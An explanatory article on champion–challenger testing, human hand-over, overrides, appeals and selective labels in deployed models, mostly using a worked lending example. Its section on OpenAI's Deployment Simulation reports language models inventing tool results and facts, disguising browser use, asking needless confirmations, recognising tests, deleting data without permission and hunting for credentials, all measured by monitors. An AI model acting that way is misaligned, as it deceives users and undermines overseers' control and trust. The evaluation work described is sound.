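# Champion–challenger testing, human hand-over and appeals for deployed machine-learning models

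## Basic terms: deployed models, challengers and human decisions

A deployed machine-learning model is a program, fitted to past cases, whose output an organisation uses to make or shape real decisions. Banks use models to decide whether to grant loans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to flag patients whose condition may worsen, and online platforms to remove posts. Champion–challenger testing compares the model in use (the champion) with a candidate to replace it (the challenger). AI laboratories face a similar choice when they replace one version of a chatbot with the next. In a human hand-over, a case passes from the model to a person. An appeal is a request from someone affected by a decision for the organisation to review and change it.

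### From score to decision

Consumer credit shows the mechanism most plainly, because for years people worked it by hand. A clerk asked the applicant ten or twelve questions, looked up the points for each answer in a printed table, and added them up. If the total, called the score, reached a threshold that management had set beforehand, the applicant got the loan. Fair Isaac, which introduced the tables in 1958, calls this threshold the "cutoff score" in its *Form 10-K* (1996), an annual filing with the US securities regulator. According to Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, the tables used addition because clerks in small-town loan offices had no calculators and found adding easier than multiplying.

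Software now does the sum, and the output is often a probability. In logistic regression, the commonest method in lending when Thomas, in *Consumer Credit Modelling*, surveyed the field, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are facts about the applicant (such as income or past missed payments), and the w's are weights fitted to match past outcomes as closely as possible. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, as can the sum on the right, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1. If the right side adds up to −2.44, p is 1/(1 + e^2.44), or about 8%. Newer models replace the sum with something harder to write down, such as hundreds of decision trees, but a lending model still produces one number per applicant.

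A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a month. Its champion approves 7,000 of them, and 5% of the approved loans default, so each month's applications produce 350 bad loans and 6,650 good ones. That default rate is fairly low. In the three real loan datasets used in *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025), between 5.5% and 18.9% of loans went bad, depending on the dataset and the period.

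The lender uses the estimated probability of default as its score, so a lower score means lower risk (many scorecards run the other way), and it approves every application that scores 10% or less. This threshold is the point at which the lender expects to break even on a loan. If a repaid loan earns 100 dollars and a default costs 900, a loan with default probability p has an expected profit of 100(1 − p) − 900p dollars, which is zero when p is 10%.

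This reasoning works only if about 10% of the applications that the model scores at 10% would default. A model is calibrated when, among the cases it scores p, a share p has the outcome. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's approved applications score about 8%. If the champion is calibrated, about 80 of them should default, give or take roughly 17 by chance if the defaults are independent. If 120 default, the champion understates the risk at this score, and the lender loses an average of 20 dollars per loan instead of earning the 20 it expected.

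The champion may still have ranked all the applicants correctly. Thomas argues that in traditional credit scoring the probabilities did not matter as long as the order was right, because the lender chose its cut-off by judgement or from observed acceptance and default rates. That reasoning holds for one model with a threshold tuned to it, but fails when a challenger replaces the champion and the old threshold is kept. With a 10% threshold, a challenger that ranked everyone exactly as the champion does, but estimated every risk at half its true size, would approve people with a true default risk of up to 20%. Thomas adds that accurate probabilities became more important when lenders began to set interest rates by risk and new international rules tied a bank's required capital to its estimates of default.

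### The label and its delay

The label is the true outcome of a case. In lending, someone has to choose how to define it. Thomas gives the example of three consecutive missed payments within twelve months. Amed and colleagues use a payment 90 days overdue within the first twelve months for one of their sets of loans, and 30 days overdue within three months for another set, of loans for two-wheeled vehicles in India. A short window makes the label available sooner but misses borrowers who default later.

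With a twelve-month definition, the invented lender cannot finish labelling January's 7,000 loans until the following January. By then it has made another 77,000, most of which have no final label. A loan can be labelled bad in its fifth month, but it can be labelled good only after the full year. Poon describes how the analysts who built early scorecards had to separate files that were definitively good from those that were "still good" or "not yet bad", knowing that a few more months might change the label. A lender that counts defaults after six months will therefore undercount them.

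The delay also affects the next model. According to Thomas, application scorecards were usually built on data from people who had applied more than two years earlier, on the assumption that the same patterns still held. Someone also has to attach an identifier to each case when the model scores it, or the outcome that arrives a year later cannot be matched to the score. DataRobot's *Challengers*, a guide to a commercial platform for running models, requires this identifier for tracking accuracy.

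The 3,000 applicants whom the lender refuses each month never produce a label for it, because they never had a loan to repay.

### Who can check a model, and when

An organisation can check a model before the model replaces another, while it is handling a case, and after a person receives the decision. Different people act at each point, with different information.

Before a replacement, the developer who built the challenger and a validator, preferably someone who had no part in building it, assess its results across thousands of cases. They can replay stored cases through the challenger, run it on current cases without using its output (a shadow run), or let it decide a random share of real cases (a live split test). If they are satisfied, the organisation makes the challenger its new champion (promotion). If a promotion goes wrong, the organisation can return to the earlier model (a rollback).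 For US banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other US agencies and considers it most relevant to banks with over 30 billion dollars in assets.

While the model is handling a case, a reviewer such as a loan officer, radiologist or content moderator can step in. The reviewer sees one file rather than thousands, but can phone an employer or order another scan, and can act before the decision takes effect. Most files never reach a reviewer. Amed and colleagues note that in digital lending, software processes most applications and flags only a few for an officer or a field visit.

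Applicants can contest a decision once they receive it. They know things about their own lives that the lender never recorded, and they have a strong reason to look for mistakes, though they seldom know their score or how the lender treated anyone else. Their role matters most when they are refused. Among refused applicants with a true default risk of 20%, well above the hypothetical lender's threshold, four out of five would have repaid. The lender never sees whether they would have, so a validator who studies only repayment records cannot tell which refusals were mistakes.

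### The origin of champion and challenger

The terms "champion" and "challenger" come from consumer credit, where they first described something broader than a model. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in 1956, and its early scorecards helped lenders decide only whether to lend. In 1969 the company began research on behaviour scoring, which rates existing customers every month from their payment history, and in 1978 it released the first commercially successful versions. Lenders have many more options with existing customers. When a customer is overdue, a lender can print a reminder on the bill, send a sterner letter, telephone, or call in a collection agency. If it has only ever sent letters, it cannot tell from its records whether telephoning would have worked better.

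Fair Isaac's *2006 Annual Report* (2006) dates the company's first automated system for managing credit accounts, later sold as TRIAD, to 1986, and Cohen's company history, *Fair, Isaac and Company*, puts the launch at about the same time. A central part of TRIAD was a program that let lenders test rival strategies on live accounts. In its 1996 filing, Fair Isaac defines the champion as the set of rules that management considers most effective at the time, and a challenger as a different set that might plausibly work better. Both ran at once, and the lender chose what fraction of accounts went to each. Lenders could start a challenger very unlike the champion on a very small fraction of accounts, to limit the possible loss, and give it more if it did well. In fiscal 1996 the company extended the method from existing accounts to new applications.

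It is hard to tell how much of the idea was Fair Isaac's alone, because most of this history comes from the company itself. Fair Isaac's *Form 10-K* (1995) names two competitors, AMS and CCN, that were selling products meant to do some of the same work. It also gives the basic reason for having challengers, which is that scorecards can become less effective as the population of applicants changes, often for reasons that nobody understands well. Thirty years later, Amed and colleagues measured this effect. They chose the best model for each of their three sets of loans and applied it, unchanged, to later borrowers. The models' AUCs fell by 4%, 7% and 16%, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer.

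Machine-learning operations (MLOps), the engineering work of deploying, monitoring and updating models, uses the same terms. The champion here is usually the model alone, whereas a credit strategy also included score thresholds and the actions that followed. MLflow's *Model Registry*, the documentation of a tool for tracking model versions, gives "champion" as an example name for the version that serves live traffic. On DataRobot's platform, up to four challengers can shadow the champion and replay its stored cases. When one of them is promoted, the old champion becomes a challenger and stays available for a rollback.

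Replaying past cases in this way does not affect customers. *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, a page on FICO's website, still uses the term for a test in which the challenger makes the actual decisions, typically in less than 10% of cases. A bank that reports a champion–challenger test may therefore have run either an experiment on its borrowers or a calculation on old files. A replay cannot show how a customer would have responded to a telephone call that nobody made, so the two methods support different conclusions.

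Researchers have since made the comparison a regular procedure. Amed and colleagues simulated this on stored loan records. Before each new production period, they trained challengers on fresh data, tested them and the current champion on the same recent loans, and promoted whichever scored highest, with a person overseeing the choice. After twelve months on loans from the American platform Lending Club, the regularly replaced champion had an AUC of 0.701, against 0.679 for the original model left alone. On small-business loans, the AUCs after twelve quarters were 0.948 and 0.889, respectively. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, leaves more to staff. When a challenger consistently does better, the software notifies designated bank officers, who review the results and promote it. In *The Challenger* (2025), Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues call the champion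 the incumbent. Their decision-maker can switch to the challenger, discard it, or wait and collect more data.

### Hand-over, override and appeal

People also take part in individual cases, and one loan application can show the different ways they do so. Suppose a man who has just changed jobs applies to the invented lender, whose database shows no current employer for him. A rule sends every application with unconfirmed income to a loan officer. This is a hand-over, which the technical literature calls deferral. The system starts it, either because of a fixed rule, as here, or because the model's output indicates doubt. The officer telephones the new employer and enters the salary. The champion then scores the completed application at 8%, and the system approves the loan.

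An override is a person's decision, made on their own initiative, to set aside an output that the model has already produced. For example, suppose a model approves a loan, but before the money is paid out, a loan officer remembers reading that the applicant's employer plans to close its local plant. She overrides the model if she cancels the approval and refuses the loan without having been prompted to review it. If the application had instead been sent to her to decide herself, with no recommendation from the model, her refusal would not be an override because there would be no output to set aside. A lender that counts such refusals as overrides will overestimate how often its staff disagree with the model.

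An appeal is a request by the affected person for a new decision, and in some jurisdictions the law entitles them to make one. Here, the applicant replies to the refusal that his contract is with another site, which is staying open, and asks for a new decision. A second officer reads the contract and grants the loan. If the applicant had written only to report that the letter gave no reason, that would have been a complaint. Researchers use the term recourse when people change their own situation to get a better decision next time, as the applicant would have done by spending six months in the new job and applying again.

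The lender can estimate hand-overs in advance by applying its income rule to last month's applications. It cannot do this for overrides, which depend on what an officer happens to know or notice. Appeals come almost entirely from people the lender has turned down, so they can reveal good borrowers among the 3,000 monthly refusals but will hardly ever identify one of the 350 approved borrowers who go on to default. The man's loan will get a label in a year only because he wrote back. A developer who later trains a challenger on the lender's files needs them to show that the champion approved this loan, one officer refused it and another granted it, because a record of only "approved" would omit both human decisions.

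## Testing a challenger without letting it decide

An organisation can learn a lot about a challenger while the champion still makes every decision. A replay or a shadow run lets it compare the two models' outputs for each case.

### Replay and shadow runs

The hypothetical lender replays a month of applications from a year ago. It freezes the challenger so that nobody can adjust it midway, then uses it to score each application from the file as it stood on the day of the decision. It stores each new score next to the champion's under the case identifier, then adds the labels. The labels already exist because the loans have run for twelve months, so the whole comparison may take an afternoon.

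Most problems in a replay involve dates. Files change after a decision, for example when a struggling borrower agrees a payment plan. A challenger given the later entry will seem to predict a default that the file already records. Amed and colleagues removed such columns, including those for payment plans and deferred payments, before training any model. The replayed cases must also be newer than the challenger's training data, so that the test measures prediction rather than memory.

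In a shadow run, every new application goes to both models. The lender acts on the champion's score and only stores the challenger's. Within a day, its engineers can see whether the challenger handles blank fields and slow credit bureaus, and whether it returns scores in time. Within a month, they know how many of the 10,000 applications it would have approved. Measuring accuracy takes longer because the lender still has to wait a year for the labels. A replay is therefore a quicker way to learn which model predicts better, while a shadow run shows whether the challenger works on current applications.

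Neither method shows how people would react to the challenger's output, because nobody receives it. In lending, with both methods, labels also exist only for loans that the champion approved (the selective labels problem).

### Scoring both models on the same cases

At its 10% threshold the champion approved all 7,000 loans in the replayed month, so its decisions do not separate the good ones from the bad. The lender can still ask a narrower question. It is thinking of tightening its lending by refusing the 260 riskiest of every 7,000 applicants it now approves, and it wants to know which model would pick them better. A model is right about a loan if it picks one that defaulted or leaves alone one that was good. The results might be:

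| | Challenger right | Challenger wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Champion right** | 6,270 | 170 |
| **Champion wrong** | 230 | 330 |

The champion is right on 6,440 loans (92.0%) and the challenger on 6,500 (92.9%). McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether a gap of this size could easily be luck. It sets aside the 6,600 loans on which the models were both right or both wrong, since these favour neither. If the models were equally good, each of the other 400 would be like the toss of a coin. The challenger would then be right on 200 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √400 / 2 = 10. It was right on 230, three standard deviations above that. With b for the cases that only the challenger got right and c for those that only the champion got right, the formula is

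z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (230 − 170) / √400 = 3.0

Luck alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 0.3% of the time.

Both models scored the same 7,000 borrowers, so neither could have had an easier set. An unpaired test assumes the sets were different and includes uncertainty for that possibility, which here hides a real difference. The standard error of the 0.86-percentage-point difference in accuracy is then about 0.45 points, and z is only 1.9, just short of the customary 1.96.

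The test assumes that the loans are independent, but one factory closure can make fifty borrowers default together. It also treats all errors alike. A rule that picked nobody would be right on 6,650 loans, more than either model, because only 350 borrowers defaulted. More important to the lender, the champion's 260 picks include 25 defaulters, while the challenger's include 55. The lender loses 900 dollars on a default and earns 100 on a good loan, so refusing the champion's picks would cost it 1,000 dollars a month, while refusing the challenger's would gain it 29,000.

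### Regression cases

The challenger's lead of 60 loans is the difference between 230 improvements and 170 regression cases, which the champion got right and the challenger gets wrong. Suppose that 15 of the 170 are defaulters whom only the champion identified. The other 155 are people who repaid, and whom the lender would refuse only if it promoted the challenger. The two accuracy figures don't show these regressions, because a challenger that corrected 60 of the champion's errors and changed nothing else would have the same accuracy and no regression cases.

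Researchers call these cases negative flips and measure them in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases, which here is 170 out of 7,000, or 2.4%. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide the number of flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 2.6%. The two rates differ more when the old model is often wrong. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. For the lender's challenger, this is 170 out of 500, or 34%.

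With language models, the numbers can be much larger. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) concerns models that grade how well a document answers a search query. Developers often upgrade such a system by changing the model name and keeping the same prompt. When the model changed from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, overall agreement with the reference grades improved, but the new version got wrong 5.7% of the grades that the older one had got right. Changing from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini under the same prompt lost 28.0% of the correct grades. A rollback can also produce regression cases. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct grades, but returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer one's.

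An update can change many individual predictions and barely raise overall accuracy, because its improvements and regressions can almost cancel out. In *MUSCLE* (2024), which covers updates within several families of language models, the updates with the smallest gains had the most negative flips, meaning cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), an updated image classifier can misclassify even cases that the old version got right with high confidence, and the risk is greatest when developers add new categories for it to learn.

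Developers can reduce the number of flips in several ways. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes a training method called focal distillation, which pushes the new model towards the old one's predictions, most strongly on examples that the old model got right. Developers can also train several new models and combine their predictions, but this multiplies the computation needed to run the system. In the 2023 study, averaging those models' weights into a single model worked as well as combining their predictions, without the extra computation. *MUSCLE* uses a small add-on trained to keep the new model compatible with the old one, which lowered the flip rate while mostly preserving the gain in performance.

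Sheng and Lu tried instead to spot likely regressions as they happen. In one of their examples, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but a newer one named the howler monkey. They compared five pairs of model versions on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new model's confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely helped. The evidence on code is limited, since one of the two programming benchmarks had only 10 to 17 negative flips per pair. Still, some signals were good enough for Sheng and Lu to sketch a system that sends risky questions back to the old model. An operator would have to keep both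 models running to use it.

### Users who know the old model's errors

A regression case can do extra harm when a person checks the model's output, because that person has learned from experience where the old model fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using paid online workers and an invented AI assistant. Each worker judged 150 times whether a box-like object was defective, either by accepting the assistant's recommendation or by pressing a "compute" button that always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing.

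At first the assistant was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every answer would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). But the assistant's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong on every blue square. A worker who discovered the rule could compute the answers for blue squares and accept the assistant's answers for the rest, earning an average of 3.2 cents an object.

Halfway through, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. In one group the update brought no new errors (the assistant might now fail only on small blue squares, for example), and the workers earned more. In another group the assistant began to fail on objects that it used to get right, and the workers earned less than they would have with no update. In the worst case, all the new errors fall on objects for which the worker has learned to accept the recommendation. Of every 100 objects,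 the worker then accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones and computes the other 20. With the study's payoffs, the worker earns an average of only 0.2 cents an object until they notice the change.

The game was artificial, with simple error rules and no room for expertise, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about a bank or a hospital. But the players could learn the new rule during the game because they saw the result of each choice at once. Learning would be harder for a loan officer, who may wait a year to find out that a loan went bad.

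Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. For the lender's challenger, the score is 6,270 out of 6,440, or 97%. In their experiment on credit risk, they trained one logistic regression on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.66. For predicting deaths in hospital, the score was 0.40. These are extreme cases, since few organisations would deploy a model trained on 200 examples.

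Their remedy changes what the new model minimises in training:

new loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and D is the same penalty counted only on cases that the old model got right. A larger λ increases the penalty for new errors. In the experiments, developers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but beyond that point each further gain reduced performance more.

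### Results for subgroups

Regressions can also be concentrated in one group of people. Bansal and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The model's replacement is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but its errors are on elderly patients. The higher accuracy gives the doctor no reason to start checking the predictions for those patients more carefully.

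The lender's 400 disagreements could hide something similar. Suppose that 100 of them concern people who recently changed jobs, and that the challenger is right on 35 of these and the champion on 65. Within this group z is −3.0, as strong a result as the overall one but in the champion's favour. Among everyone else, the challenger is right on 195 and the champion on 105. The lender might then keep the champion for recent job changers, or investigate how the challenger's output is affected by a short employment record.

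Small groups are harder to judge. If the models disagree on only four loans in a group and one model is right on all four, that is weak evidence, since a fair coin lands the same way four times in a row one time in eight. A lender that tests twenty groups at the usual 5% level should also expect about one false alarm, so it is safer to choose the groups before seeing the results. The lender also needs to know who belongs to each group. Amed and colleagues could not check whether their regularly replaced champion treated people of different sexes and races equally well, because their data recorded neither.

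### The best of many challengers

A developer usually builds several challengers. *PDx*, by Amed and colleagues, simulates a contest with eight new challengers in each round. Four learning methods (logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and neural networks) each produce two models, one trained on all the data so far and one on a moving window that drops the oldest loans. In the published algorithm, a challenger wins if it outscores the champion by any margin.

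Such a contest tends to overstate the winner's performance. Suppose that the champion and all eight challengers have a true AUC of 0.700, and that each measured value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.005. The highest of the eight challengers will then score about 0.707 on average. The champion will come top only one time in nine, and the other eight times the lender will replace it with a model that is no better. In practice the errors are partly correlated because all the models are tested on the same loans, which reduces the overstatement. But the margins between models can also be small. On the Lending Club loans, the two XGBoost challengers were within 0.006 of each other in every round.

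The remedy is a test set of cases that were not used to build or choose the challengers. The lender picks a winner on one set of loans, then compares only that winner with the champion on another. Splitting the data leaves fewer loans for each comparison. If the lender used half of its 7,000 loans to choose and half to confirm, and the models differed at the same rate, the second half would give about 115 wins to 85 and a z of 2.1 instead of 3.0. If the winner fails and the lender tries the runner-up on the same loans, it is now using those loans to choose a challenger, so they no longer provide a fresh test.

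If there are too few loans to split, the lender can require a larger margin. To keep the risk of a false win at 2.5% over the whole contest, it should require a z of about 2.7 for the best of eight challengers and 3.2 for the best of forty. The challenger with a z of 3.0 would pass as the best of eight but not as the best of forty, so a validator needs to know how many models the developer tried.

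After each promotion, *PDx* tested the models on later loans that had not influenced the choice. The results support the routine as a whole more than they support individual promotions. In all three sets of loans, the regularly replaced champion did at least as well in every period as the best original model left unchanged. In the tenth month of the vehicle loans, however, the newly promoted model had an AUC of 0.588 on the later loans, while a losing rival had 0.608. But in the last quarter of the small-business loans, an older champion kept its place and went on to score 0.948, while the newest version of the same method would have scored 0.905.

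### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

AI laboratories can replay conversations much as a lender replays applications. OpenAI does this before it releases a new model for ChatGPT, and calls the method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and check its forecasts across four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI uses the replay to estimate how often the new model will misbehave, rather than to find out which model is right more often, as a lender does.

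The researchers draw messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the candidate write a new reply in place of the old model's. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Another language model then acts as a grader, using fixed instructions to count the known kinds. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. After the release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations.

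The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. It filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team saw the results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which are a fair test of prediction but came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

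The best-known result is about predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", past messages that had led models to misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation predicted 20 of 27 correctly and the challenging prompts 16.

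As in McNemar's test, only the cases where the two methods differ help to compare them. They differed on five of the 13 changes, and the simulation was right on all five. If the two methods were equally likely to be right in each of these cases, one of them would be right on all five about 6% of the time. Three of the five concern extremist content, where the challenging prompts produced no violations from either model and so gave no direction of change. The result favours the simulation but rests on very few cases.

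Predicting the actual rates proved harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so that a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or as 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. A few of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, show the range:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
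|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast that this behaviour would almost disappear, but its rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates really changed, but this is less useful than it sounds because a developer does not know in advance which rates will change.

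To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the measured rates, so any gap came from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, because it started from older conversations. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed.

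OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unlisted kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. In their check of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, which let them rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000. A disastrous failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI therefore still runs tests that try to provoke such failures.

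A model may behave better than usual if it recognises a test, which is a weakness of those provocative tests that replay largely avoids. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and about 99% or more of the material in standard test suites.

This advantage may not last. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report published with the model, OpenAI (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Because both models replayed every task, faults in the simulation should affect both and partly cancel out. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission,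 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. McNemar's z for this difference is 3.8 if no task was flagged for both models, and higher if any was. The difference remained when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness of a test. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did, a regression hidden by the totals.

Checking forecasts against later events requires a stable method. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It could check another forecast from the simulation, that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work. Monitoring of staff use found an increase of similar size.

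Better software cannot remove the older model's influence on the conversations being replayed. The older model wrote all the earlier replies, and the user's next message responds to them. If the candidate would have asked a clarifying question at the start, a replay from the fifth message continues a conversation that would never have taken place. Users may also bring different tasks to a more capable model. To get some measure of how much the source conversations matter, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people had held with much older models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method also stops after a single reply, because simulating several turns brought no clear improvement in early experiments, so the forecasts leave out whatever the user would have said next.

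## Testing a challenger on live cases

The hypothetical lender's replay covered only loans that the champion had approved. The challenger would also approve 600 of the 3,000 applications that the champion refuses each month. The lender gains 100 dollars on each good loan and loses 900 on each default, so it would gain 12,000 dollars if 8% of those 600 people defaulted and lose 30,000 if 15% did. It cannot tell from its files which rate is closer to the truth, because they contain no labels for refused applicants.

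### Selective labels

Labels are selective when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give each case a true label Y* and a decision D. The data include Y* if D is 1 (the lender approves the loan) and a blank if D is 0. Courts have the same problem with bail, since a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

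Most of the outcomes in a file can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications to Lending Club from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans with a known outcome. The other 86% were rejected. Collecting more data of this kind may never reveal a model's mistakes. In a toy example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of case, and all cases of that kind have the same label. However much data the decision-maker collects, none of it shows whether the model is wrong about the other cases.

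Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could measure the effect in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because Monedo, which makes small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% missed payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved normally. When the researchers estimated a model's AUC from normally approved loans alone, the typical error was 0.12, more than five times the gain Amed and colleagues got from regular replacement on Lending Club loans. Part of the error would cancel when a lender compares two models, but not if the models differ mainly on people the champion refuses.

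Lenders have long guessed how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The crudest guess is that all of them would have defaulted. In the Monedo data, training on that guess lowered the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668. Kozodoi and colleagues' method, which guesses labels for a selected few of the refused applicants, raised it from 0.798 to 0.817. They had more success with evaluating models than with training them. They used an existing model's scores as rough probabilities of default for refused applicants, drew possible labels from those probabilities many times, and averaged the results. The typical error in AUC fell to 0.011.

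But without the random sample, nobody could have known that these guesses were good. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a correction that its author had helped apply to a German bank's data. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The paper concludes that the data cannot identify what the method is supposed to correct.

### Approving some applicants at random

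The direct remedy is to lend to a few people whom the champion refuses. If the lender approves a random 5% of its refusals, it makes 150 extra loans a month. At a default rate of 20%, these loans cost it 15,000 dollars a month, or about 4% of its profit. It can spend less by sampling only the 600 applications a month on which the challenger disagrees with the champion. Approving 5% of those gives 360 loans in a year. If about 10% default, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a default rate of 8% from one of 15%.

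*Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes a version of this method that Karlan and Zinman helped to design and that a lender near Manila used. The software refused applicants who scored below 31 out of 100 and approved those who scored above 59. Applicants who scored from 31 to 45 had a 60% chance of approval, and those who scored from 46 to 59 had an 85% chance.

Low scorers are then too rare among the loans, so a plain average understates the risk. The lender can correct this by dividing each outcome by the probability of approval:

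estimated defaults among all applicants = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

The sum runs over the approved loans, y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability with which the lender approved that application. Here is an example with the Manila probabilities and invented defaults:

| Score band | Applicants | Probability of approval | Loans | Defaults | Defaults ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
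| Low | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 90 | 150 |
| High | 1,000 | 85% | 850 | 68 | 80 |

The plain default rate is 158 out of 1,450, or 10.9%. The weighted estimate is 230 out of 2,000, or 11.5%, which is the rate the lender would expect if it approved everybody in both bands. To judge a challenger, the lender sums only over the loans that the challenger would have approved. The estimate is noisy when the probability of approval is small, because each loan then carries a large weight. If the lender approves one in twenty of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each of those loans counts as twenty, so one extra default adds twenty to the estimated number of defaults.

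The method assumes that the lender knows each case's chance of getting a label, and that this chance is above zero for every case the challenger would approve. The Manila lender learned nothing about applicants who scored below 31. For the others, the chance of getting a label was lower than the software's 60% or 85%, because 351 of the 1,272 applications it approved never became loans. Some applicants withdrew and others failed later checks. If those people were riskier than the rest, the weights are slightly wrong.

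Lenders without any random approvals sometimes estimate each applicant's probability of approval from their records. They must then assume that labels are missing at random, which means that nothing outside the recorded data influenced both approval and repayment. This assumption fails if an officer refuses someone because of a court judgment that isn't in the model's data. A fixed threshold gives refused applicants a zero probability of approval, so there are no loans like theirs to weight. In the Monedo data, weighting by estimated probabilities ranked slightly below ignoring refused applicants as a way of evaluating models. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results when labels are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of a label, but only a range when a judge has used unrecorded information.

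### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Few people would accept a court releasing defendants at random to improve a data set, but many courts already assign cases at random to judges who differ in leniency. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains how to use such differences and lists loan officers among the decision-makers who vary in this way.

Two loan officers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applications. The lenient one approves 800, of which 60 default, and the strict one approves 700, of which 40 default. The two groups differ only by chance, so the lenient officer's 100 extra approvals produced 20 extra defaults. The applicants on whom the officers would disagree therefore default about 20% of the time, although nobody can identify them individually.

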